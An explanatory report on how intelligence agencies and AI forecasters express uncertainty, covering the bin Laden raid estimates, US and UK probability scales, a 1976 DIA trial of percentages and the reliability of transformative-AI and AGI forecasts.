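In the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Friedman and Zeckhauser collected accounts of a meeting that March at which his advisers gave him their probabilities that he was there. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden went as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Most advisers said about 80%, and a few went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that a week after the raid, he told a television interviewer that it had been "a 55-45 situation".

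If Obama meant 50% as a probability, he gave the lowest estimates too much weight, because the average of his advisers' estimates (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%) is 69%. Kay disputes that reading in *The Point Of Probabilities*. Kay writes that Obama was deciding without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and that Obama later said the advisers' probabilities "disguised uncertainty". If Kay is right, Obama meant by "50/50" that nobody knew, and the advisers' numbers had been of very little use to him.

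Either way, the advisers left the president to work out what their disagreement meant. They could have started by asking why they disagreed. Morell thought everyone had seen the same intelligence and that past experience explained the differences. He had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, which had made him wary of partial evidence. When people have the same evidence, Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend averaging their estimates, with more weight on the more credible ones. Leaving out the lowest figure, which came from a "Red Team" whose job was to challenge the others, raises the average to 78%. Also leaving out the estimate from the team leader, who may have been too attached to the theory, gives 70%. All three averages are well above a coin flip.

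Averaging advisers' probabilities is a mistake when the advisers know different things. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both initially see a 5% chance that one country will attack another. One learns that the potential attacker is secretly importing arms and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should give a higher estimate than either analyst. If the two clues are independent evidence, the probability is about 84%.

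Friedman and Zeckhauser would also have told Obama how far the estimate might move if he waited. Suppose the combined figure was 70%. The advisers might have exhausted their sources, so that a month later their estimate would be between 60% and 80%. Or they might have had a 35% chance of confirming within the month that bin Laden was there, a 15% chance of ruling it out and a 50% chance of learning nothing. The probability is 70% in both cases, but waiting offers much only in the second. Obama could have weighed the benefit of waiting against the risk that bin Laden would notice the surveillance and leave.

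Obama could also have asked how low the probability would have to be for him to call off the raid. If his threshold was 40%, almost all his advisers' estimates were already above it, and the meeting could have moved on to whether the helicopters would get in and out. Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't show that 95% was the best estimate, just as his absence wouldn't have proved the Red Team right.

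### How far does this apply to forecasts of AI?

None of the experiments in this section involved AI, and Friedman and colleagues say their findings do not directly apply outside national security. The misreadings are the findings most likely to apply to AI. Officials and members of the public responded to the hostage scenario in much the same way, and the credibility results were broadly similar across volcanoes, floods, fires and stocks.

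The finding that numbers make officials cautious is harder to apply to AI policy. In a hostage rescue, the riskier option is obvious. A lawmaker who hears "60%" instead of "likely" might become warier of letting AI companies carry on, or warier of passing a law to restrain them, depending on which seems riskier. Seeking more information helps only if useful information is coming. Obama's advisers could hope to learn something within a month, but the best evidence about automated AI research may arrive only when the automation is nearly complete.

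The lessons of the Abbottabad meeting apply only in part. The advisers' estimates couldn't change whether bin Laden was in the compound, but whether companies automate AI research by 2028 depends partly on what governments do after hearing the forecast. Officials also can't average Clark's 60% with Kokotajlo's 50%, because the two men forecast different events. If insiders from several companies forecast the same event, officials would need to know how much each relied on private evidence. Clark relied mainly on public information, so another forecaster who had read the same benchmarks and reached a similar number would add little. Two insiders who had each seen a different unreleased system would add much more, and the average of their estimates could be too low.

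The participants in these studies also had to read the probabilities and answer questions about them, which senators don't have to do. Hardly any of the lawmakers who responded to the insiders' warnings in the autumn of 2026 repeated a number. On that evidence, officials are more likely to overlook a percentage than to trust it too much.

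## How do intelligence agencies report uncertainty to decision-makers?

US intelligence agencies mostly report probabilities in words rather than percentages, and analysts can no longer choose those words freely. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the *Analytic Standards* of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives analysts a short list of words and a percentage range for each. It also covers much of what else a reader needs, such as the evidence behind a judgment and the signs that would show it was going wrong.

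### Two failures and a directive

In October 2002, US agencies produced a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Its main judgments began with "we assess" or "we judge", such as the judgment that all key aspects of Iraq's biological weapons programme were active. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, point out that such verbs tell readers little more than that a statement is probably true. An analyst could write "we judge" whether the probability was 55% or 95%. The estimate also gave confidence levels without explaining what they meant, according to a 2019 National Intelligence University research note released by ODNI (2024). The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and searched for the weapons but did not find them.

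That estimate and the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring regular checks on intelligence reports, including whether they "properly caveat and express uncertainties". In March 2005 a commission on the Iraq failure found that analysts had not adequately stated the assumptions behind their most critical judgments, and called for routine ways of "quantifying uncertainty".

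ODNI issued the first version of the directive in 2007. It required analysts to state their confidence in each judgment but did not define confidence. In 2007 and 2008, officials drafted rules for expressing uncertainty but never approved them, so the directive had no list of probability words until the revision of January 2015. The U.S. Intelligence Community's website dates the latest revision to June 2023. Recent amendments mostly concern annual training and the role of the ombudsman.

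### What an analyst has to put in a report

The directive has five general standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft":

1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods.
2. Express the uncertainty in major judgments and explain where it comes from.
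3. Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyse alternatives.
5. Address what matters to the reader, including the implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain whether a judgment has changed.
8. Make judgments as accurate as the information allows.
9. Use charts, maps and other visual information where they help.

NIU's examples of good and bad wording involve two fictional countries, Sylvania and Freedonia. Suppose an analyst thinks Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia by the end of June. To meet the first standard, she might explain that she is relying on satellite pictures of tanks near the border and on messages from one Sylvanian officer. The officer's last message is six weeks old, and he hates his government, so he may exaggerate its plans. ODNI lists the age of information and a source's motivation and possible bias among the factors analysts can describe.

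She also assumes that Sylvania's generals would obey an order to attack. If her forecast depends on this, she should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. The main alternative is that the tanks are there to frighten Freedonia into a trade deal, and she should discuss how likely that is. She should name indicators, the observable signs that would change her judgment. Field hospitals near the border would make an invasion more likely, and tanks returning to their barracks would make it less likely. If her last report called an invasion unlikely, she should point out the change and explain whether new information or different reasoning caused it. If another agency disagrees with her, she should report that too.

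A minister who reads only that an invasion is "likely" can do little except decide whether to trust the analyst. With the full report, he could ask for more recent information from inside Sylvania's army, or have someone watch for field hospitals.

ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Much of this is advice, though. Within the nine standards, ODNI uses "must" to give orders only in the rules about probability words and confidence levels, and elsewhere it mostly uses "should", sometimes softened by "as appropriate".

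### The American and British scales

US intelligence analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence strongly encourages them not to mix the sets, and a report that does must state that corresponding terms mean the same thing. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick.

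| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% | likely, probable | about 55–75% |
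| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales match closely above 55% and diverge in the middle. If analysts in both countries agreed that an event had a 42% chance, the Americans would have to call it "unlikely" and the British would call it a "realistic possibility". An official who read both reports might think the two countries disagreed. The British scale has no term for an exactly even chance and has other gaps, such as between 35% and 40%. The American ranges share endpoints, so an event with a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

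British officials used academic research to choose yardstick terms that would match how an average reader understands them. "Realistic possibility" may have been a poor choice. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the epidemiologist Kucharski reports that people's answers in a large quiz on probability phrases varied more for this phrase than for any other. The phrase has reached a wide public because Defence Intelligence, part of the UK's Ministry of Defence, uses the yardstick in the assessments of the war in Ukraine that it posts on social media.

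Neither list includes "might" or "could". The British guidance criticizes sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen" because they imply a judgment without stating it clearly. American analysts once defined "might" officially. From 2005 the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, printed a box explaining that "might" meant the agencies could not assess the likelihood, and that "we cannot rule out" meant an event was improbable but serious enough to mention.

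The British guidance tells analysts to use words instead of percentages so that readers don't think a judgment is more precise than it is. In the United States, ODNI lists percentages beneath two rows of words but doesn't specify whether an analyst may write "65%" instead of "likely".

### Keeping likelihood and confidence apart

American intelligence analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that an invasion is likely" could mean that an invasion will probably happen, though the evidence is thin, or that it probably won't. After senior officials complained about such statements, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts in 2013 to state the two separately in the president's daily briefing and the National Intelligence Council's products. A 2015 directive extended the rule to every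 intelligence agency.

Separating probability from confidence only helps if a report includes both. The US intelligence agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election included a scale of probability words, but Friedman and colleagues note that its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". Readers couldn't tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less probable, or thought it was just as probable but judged the evidence weaker.

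Agencies also disagreed about what confidence meant. NIU found that most used the same three levels (high, moderate and low) but applied different criteria. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources, and some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how difficult the question was and whether someone might be deceiving them. Suppose a single well-placed source reports that Sylvania's president has decided to invade. An agency that looks mainly at sourcing might have high confidence in the forecast, while one that also considers how hard it is to know a president's mind, and whether the source is a plant, might have low confidence. A reader could mistake this difference in definitions for a disagreement about Sylvania.

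Even after the 2015 revision, agencies were still issuing new guidance on confidence in December 2018, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate", which tells a reader very little. One analyst wrote in an internal discussion that the agencies were trying to use one scale for ideas that need at least two. The NIU researchers set out four options: better guidance on the existing levels, a more rigorous version of them, a replacement, or no change. They also noted that the things that make an event seem probable, such as good sources and sound reasoning, also make an analyst confident, so people find probability and confidence hard to separate even when the definitions are clear.

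British analysts use a single set of criteria. They rate the information they have, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They then write a statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgment and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. This statement is probably more useful to a minister than the rating, because "we have no recent source inside the army" is easier to act on than "moderate confidence". The British guidance gives no evidence on whether ministers understand the ratings better than American officials understand theirs.

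### The 1976 trial of percentages

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) once printed percentages in its own reports, but in 2015 it told its analysts that it did not condone them. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes the earlier practice, drawing on declassified files and interviews.

The pressure came from readers. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, was tired of phrases such as "it is believed" and "hostilities possibly will". One of his staff, Anthony Cordesman, complained in 1975 that readers often could not tell how reliable the data were. DIA's leaders were sympathetic. Daniel Graham, its director until shortly before the trial, had worked under Sherman Kent and had Kent's table of probability words printed inside the cover of the agency's estimates. Samuel Wilson, who took over in May 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence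 analysts could be more precise too.

In January 1976, DIA began labeling judgments in some of its reports with a percentage for the probability that the judgment was right and a letter, from A (high) to C (low), for the analyst's confidence in the source material. The agency was separating likelihood from confidence almost forty years before the directive required it.

At the end of the trial, DIA surveyed 750 readers of its short notices on current events, and 128 (17%) replied. Most of those who replied liked the percentages, which they thought made DIA's judgments and the briefings based on them more credible. They had little enthusiasm for the letters. They found expressions of uncertainty most useful in reports on current events, less useful in longer-range estimates and least useful in reference material. Readers who liked the experiment may have been more willing to reply.

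In July 1976 DIA dropped the letters and began giving percentages for every major judgment in the notices. The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably for another two years in some form. The White House budget office noted in a 1978 report that one group of Pentagon officials had singled out the numbers for praise.

Analysts were more doubtful, and several who took part warned that percentages could suggest more precision than the data or an analyst's "hunch" justified. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the notices, recalled that the numbers "did not always work well", partly because some analysts had too little training and partly because the agency did not consistently track whether its judgments came true. Without that record, analysts could not check their calibration. DIA had arranged courses on probability, but a CIA officer who took one found no support for using it back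 in the office.

Marchio found no document that explains why the trial ended, but he thinks one of the main reasons was that its supporters left. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson about seven months later, and the committee through which Pentagon officials had pressed for change no longer existed. Eugene Tighe, who ran the agency from 1977 to 1981, had doubted that quantifying uncertainty "could be done or would be useful". The agencies were also busy with congressional investigations, budget cuts and foreign crises.

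Few readers outside the Pentagon seem to have minded the lack of numbers. In an April 1977 study, none of the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed mentioned the numerical experiments as an example to follow. They seemed satisfied with "probably" and "likely", although they admitted that the words meant different things to different readers.

Numbers reappeared in some intelligence estimates in the 1980s and 1990s. A 1983 estimate of the Soviet space programme defined five levels of probability in percentages, and at least four estimates between 1992 and 1994 gave odds or percentages for key judgments. The NSA moved away from numbers. The Intercept's *Write Right* (2018) reproduces a June 2005 column for the agency's staff, in which a veteran asked whether "possible" and "probable" still stood for 20% and 80%. The board that oversaw the agency's reports advised staff to use words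 they were comfortable with and could defend, though the commission on Iraq had asked for the opposite three months earlier. The board compared official scales to the formula for measuring great poems that a teacher reads out in the film *Dead Poets Society*.

### How much accuracy does the scale lose?

Under the directive, an analyst who thinks an event has a 72% chance writes "likely", which covers everything from 55% to 80%. Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy this rounding loses, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers, who gave percentages for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers replaced each percentage with the middle of its band, so that 72% became 67.5%, and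 calculated how much the average Brier score, the squared error of the forecasts, got worse. They then did the same with coarser scales.

| Scale | Increase in error, all forecasters | Increase in error, best forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The directive's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands (low, moderate and high confidence) | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two bands ("we assess" or "we judge") | 31.4% | 562% |

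The best forecasters, the top 2% in each year, lost so much because they could often tell very improbable events from merely improbable ones. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives an event a 1% chance, for an expected Brier score of 0.0099. The directive's lowest band rounds her forecast to 3%, which raises the score by about 4%. Seven equal bands would round it to about 7% and raise the score by more than a third. Two bands would round it to 25% and make the score nearly seven times as high. A few questions account for much of the best forecasters' average loss. Their median loss under the directive's bands was 1.7%.

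Friedman and colleagues conclude that the directive's scale consistently reduces accuracy, but for most forecasters the loss is tiny. The study is much stronger evidence against "we judge" and against using confidence levels in place of probabilities, habits seen in the 2002 Iraq estimate and the 2017 election assessment. The loss is probably larger in practice, because the calculation assumes that readers take each word to mean the exact middle of its official band, and the climate experiments suggest that many don't.

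Rounding to seven equal bands occasionally helped. It made the typical forecast slightly more accurate when ordinary forecasters gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, presumably because they had been overconfident. Officials who answered in percentages in the 2017 experiment were also overconfident. Forecasters who had an hour of training in probability, worked in teams or answered more questions could reliably make finer distinctions, while education and skill with numbers made almost no difference.

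On average, the tournament's questions closed 76 days after a forecast. Friedman and colleagues warn that their data can't show how much precision helps in forecasts that look several years ahead. A 60% forecast for an event two and a half years away may contain no more usable information than "likely".

### Do analysts use the scale?

In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the directive's framework. Analysts wrote "likely" and "unlikely" without consulting the scale, and sometimes argued over "likely" versus "very likely" when the reader only needed to know that something was likely. The analyst proposes four categories instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points.

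This is one person's recollection, but the 2017 election assessment is a prominent example of the same thing. The objection about five-point precision is weaker, because only the bands at the two ends are that narrow, and "likely" is 25 points wide. Tournament forecasters who could use any percentage mostly chose multiples of five or ten, and the best of them could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability. The difference between "likely" and "very likely" can also matter a great deal to the reader. Under the directive, a rescue that is "likely" to succeed could have a 45% chance of failing, while one that is "very likely" to succeed has at most a 20% chance of failing.

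Friedman and colleagues found that using three equal categories reduced accuracy by 11.8%, while using the directive's seven reduced it by 0.7%. They didn't test four, but the loss would probably fall somewhere in between. That loss might be acceptable if analysts ignore the seven categories but would use four. Nobody seems to have compared the two systems in an agency.

The former analyst's best point is that much intelligence reaches officials by email or telephone, where nobody consults a scale. Clark similarly went from "could be buildable" to "arrives" when a member of Congress asked him a follow-up question. A scale for written reports does little to keep wording consistent in such exchanges.

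### What the rules take for granted

A company could easily copy the directive's wording rules, but the directive was written for analysts who have no stake in what the government decides. Analysts are not allowed to shape an assessment to support a policy, and their agencies do not recommend policies. Anthropic's March 2025 submission included both a forecast of powerful AI and a request for 50 gigawatts of electricity. An intelligence analyst who used that forecast would treat the company as a source and describe its motives along with its expertise.

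The agencies also work hard to enforce the standards. Analysts must train in them every year, and each agency reviews its own reports against them. Every year, ODNI evaluates hundreds of reports from across the agencies, surveys thousands of analysts and managers, interviews hundreds of senior readers, and reports the results to Congress. The former analyst's complaint suggests that, despite this, not everyone uses the scale.

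Laws and offices don't guarantee independence either. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* describes how the Trump administration has removed senior intelligence staff, revoked clearances and reassigned analysts without any change in the related laws. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that the firings are teaching analysts to keep quiet. ODNI's workforce fell from about 2,000 in January 2025 to about 1,300 by mid-June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

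An analyst who thinks her superiors have bent a judgment for political reasons can take it to an ombudsman. She normally has to try her own agency's procedures first, but she can go straight to ODNI's ombudsman if she believes those procedures won't keep her name confidential. The ombudsman cannot hold any other post in ODNI and can open an inquiry. At an AI company, a researcher who thinks the policy team has moved a forecast date earlier to help win a subsidy has no ombudsman to turn to unless the company has chosen to appoint one.

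## Can anyone give a reliable probability for transformative AI?

An intelligence analyst choosing between "likely" and "unlikely" usually has evidence to work from, such as satellite pictures of tanks. Forecasters of transformative AI have benchmark trends and investment figures, but no past case to learn from. Some researchers conclude that governments should give such probabilities no weight.

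### The case against numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask how a forecaster could convince a sceptic that a probability is right. They are writing about the chance that AI causes human extinction, but much of their reasoning also applies to transformative AI.

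A forecaster could estimate the probability from a set of similar past events, called a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the crash records of other drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%. For political events the choice is less obvious. In 2015, someone estimating the chance that Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency changes. For AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

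The forecaster could instead calculate a probability from a theory. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact that nobody has seen, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how impacts become rarer with size. The best-known calculation for AI assumes that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes in the assumptions can move the predicted date by decades.

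Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their judgment. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions) argued for months about extinction risks, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

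We often trust people who can't explain their judgment if they have been right many times before. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good track record doesn't justify this trust when the events are rare. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. The second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet it would take about a trillion forecasts before the first could be expected to have the better Brier score.

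This objection is much weaker for probabilities in the middle of the scale, like those that insiders have given for automated AI research. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% to each event in a series, another gives 30%, and 60% is correct. After about thirty events, the first has a 95% chance of having the better score. But automated AI research hasn't arrived even once, so we have no outcomes to score these forecasts against.

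Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a government restricting the release of AI models has to justify this to the people who lose by it, and that a hunch is a poor justification even when stated as a percentage. They describe how Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only for an estimate about a thousand times lower. In their view, experts put precise-looking numbers on vague fears, and policymakers take only a vague fear from those numbers.

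### What a government does without a number

Suppose a labour ministry could spend $1 billion on retraining centres, which would save $20 billion if transformative AI arrived by 2040 and nothing otherwise. The centres are worth building if the chance of that is above 5%. A minister who refuses to estimate the chance and builds nothing is acting as though it were below 5%. She may be right, but she has given no reasoning that others can check.

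Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. That works for cheap measures, such as hiring people who can test AI systems, but governments can't use it to decide whether to take expensive ones. They also tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor had put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable principle of government but doesn't reduce the risk.

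Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and they would welcome forecasts of AI milestones in policy. Someone who has been right about several milestones has earned some trust on the next. But the milestones that are easiest to check may not be the ones a government cares about. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by scores on graduate exams.

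Automated AI research is harder to forecast than an exam score but easier to forecast than extinction. It has no precedent, but some steps toward it can be measured, such as the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore weakens Hubinger's ">10%" for extinction much more than Clark's 60% for automated AI research.

### What a panel of outsiders expects

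The Forecasting Research Institute is now trying to build the missing track record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel (LEAP) that answers a new set of questions about AI every month for three years. It began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer too. Panellists explain their reasoning, and the institute can compare their forecasts with what happens.

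The panel has come closest to giving a probability for transformative AI in a question about 2040, which uses forecaster Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by their effect on society. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with "technologies of the century" such as electricity. They gave 24% to the next level, which includes agriculture, and 11% to the top level, which includes the rise of humans. The top two levels together are roughly what people mean by transformative AI, so the experts gave it about a 35% chance (24% plus 11%) by 2040, up from 32% in summer 2025. The superforecasters' 2026 estimate was slightly lower.

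Heads of AI companies expect larger changes, and much sooner. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That May he said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The panel's median expert expected white-collar employment to still grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% on the existing trend. Panellists from the AI industry gave much the same forecasts as the economists and policy researchers, so the executives' views also differ from those of people in their own industry.

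### A vote share reported as a probability

The first surveys also asked about three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the "slow" one, it is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The institute wrote in November 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

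The survey asked for the percentage of panellists who, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of AI progress, rather than for those chances. If AI stalled completely, "slow" would still be the best match, so the 28% also covers outcomes with less progress than the slow scenario describes.

A predicted share of votes also differs from a probability. One expert might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but the first thinks "rapid" has almost no chance of winning the vote, and the second thinks it has a 23% chance.

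Readers pointed out both problems online within days, and one of the panel's forecasters admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected its text, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Anyone who had already written down "a 23% chance" had recorded a probability that the survey did not measure.

The institute worded the question oddly because nobody can directly measure whether progress has been "rapid". Making a future panel the judge gives the question a rule for resolving it. In 2026 the institute kept the panel but asked more clearly for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical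 occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. If it does, their median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century, the overall chance is about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and about 20% by 2039, though multiplying medians is only approximate. Reporting that "experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050" would therefore overstate the forecast. Clark's 60% by the end of 2028 is for a different event, AI building its own successors, which could happen inside a company long before anyone sells a system that meets the panel's definition. Still, somebody who expects that by 2028 would presumably put the chance of AGI by 2039 well above 20%.

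### A prize problem solved early

In August and September 2025 the panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics with a $1 million prize for each. Mathematicians had solved only one of them in 25 years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, and for 2030 a quarter of them said 50% or more while a quarter said 10% or less.

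On 5 September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem about 88 hours after the first of them started work, according to a company account quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) put the number of agents at around 10,000. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in November 2026. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind the proof checker Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* described an earlier attempt in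 which Claude, told to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, quickly gave up and turned to a related question.

An official should trust the panel less on such questions after one miss, although one miss doesn't prove that the median expert was badly calibrated. Suppose she had thought the panel's forecast of 10% by 2027 three times as credible as a rival forecast of 60%. The event has now happened, and the rival had given it six times the panel's probability, so she should now consider the rival forecast twice as credible as the panel's.

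This applies to AI and mathematics, and only partly to anything else. Several panellists who gave high numbers had pointed out that mathematics suits AI because a proof can be checked. A new drug also needs trials and a regulator's approval. There is also a selection effect, since people are discussing this forecast because it came true early, and most of the panel's questions have not yet reached their dates. But another of its forecasts nearly came true early too. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by December AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, on METR's measure. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

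Insiders did fairly well on the mathematics question. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a prize problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Panellists with high forecasts often cited this as strong evidence. Those with low forecasts mostly didn't mention it or dismissed statements by companies. One quoted the president of the institute that awards the prizes as saying that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. A rival company solved a prize problem about two months after Hassabis's year and a half ended in July 2026.

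That doesn't mean executives' forecasts are reliable in general. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. But Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks.

Some of the panel's low numbers may have come from the wording. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and several panellists said this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible, so they were apparently forecasting an award while others were forecasting a proof. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, even if a computer has already checked the proof. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

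### How far the estimates have moved

Forecasts of human-level AI have changed so much in a few years that the size of the changes is evidence about how reliable the forecasts are. Sarma and colleagues collected examples of these changes.

| Forecast | Earlier central estimate | Later central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
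| AI researchers: full automation of labour | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus: AGI, by the site's own criteria | about 2070 (2020) | about 2033 (early 2026) |
| Calculation from the brain's computation | about 2050 (2020) | about 2030 (with newer trends) |

Sarma and colleagues treat the direction the forecasts share as a robust signal, but rate predictions of a specific year and forecasts of economic effects as the least reliable evidence. They also cite a study of 95 older predictions, in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. The shared direction is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers, Metaculus users and modellers see the same new systems and read one another's forecasts.

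A forecaster who has taken all the evidence into account shouldn't be able to guess which way their next revision will go. Years of revisions towards earlier dates therefore suggest that forecasters repeatedly underreacted to the progress they saw. An official might reasonably suspect that the current medians are still too late, but some forecasts have moved later. In late 2025, Kokotajlo changed his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

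Forecasts can also alter what they predict. Moore's law is the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate. Chipmakers adopted it as a shared schedule, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A confident forecast of when AGI will arrive may likewise attract investment that speeds its arrival or prompt regulation that delays it.

### Separating ignorance from likelihood

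*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to show how little a forecaster knows, using a die as its main example. Lohn wrote it for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

You have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. If you assume the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But you have firm evidence of a star on only one side in six. Lohn calls this figure, 17%, the Belief in a star. You have ruled out a star on only two sides, so as many as four could have one. He calls that figure, 67%, the Plausibility.

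He writes this as three numbers that add up to one: the evidence for the event, the evidence against it, and the remaining ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. The probability is the first divided by the sum of the first two, which for the die is (1/6) ÷ (3/6), or one in three.

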